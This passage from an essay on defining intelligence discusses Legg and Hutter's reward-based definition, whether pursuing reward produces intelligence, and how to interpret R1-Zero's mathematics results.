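The definition would still hold if pursuing reward weren't what produces intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's score doesn't depend on whether a policy came from pursuing reward or from imitating people. A school can measure learning by exam marks even if paying pupils for marks is a poor way to teach them. But the definition would be less fruitful, because engineers could no longer expect to produce intelligence just by training an agent on the quantity that measures it.

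Even if pursuing reward produces intelligence, it does not follow that intelligence should be defined as long-term reward. Practice produces good violinists, but nobody defines musicianship as practice. Abel and colleagues, in their work on Markov reward, leave open whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour. That question matters to someone who thinks intelligence is a way of reasoning, but it does not affect Legg and Hutter's definition, which depends only on the reward an agent receives.

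The distinction also affects how to read a result such as R1-Zero's. The 77.9% measures how well the finished model does at competition mathematics, while the gain of 62.3 percentage points is the better starting point for judging what reward contributed. The model had learned to read, calculate and write out an argument before it earned any reward.
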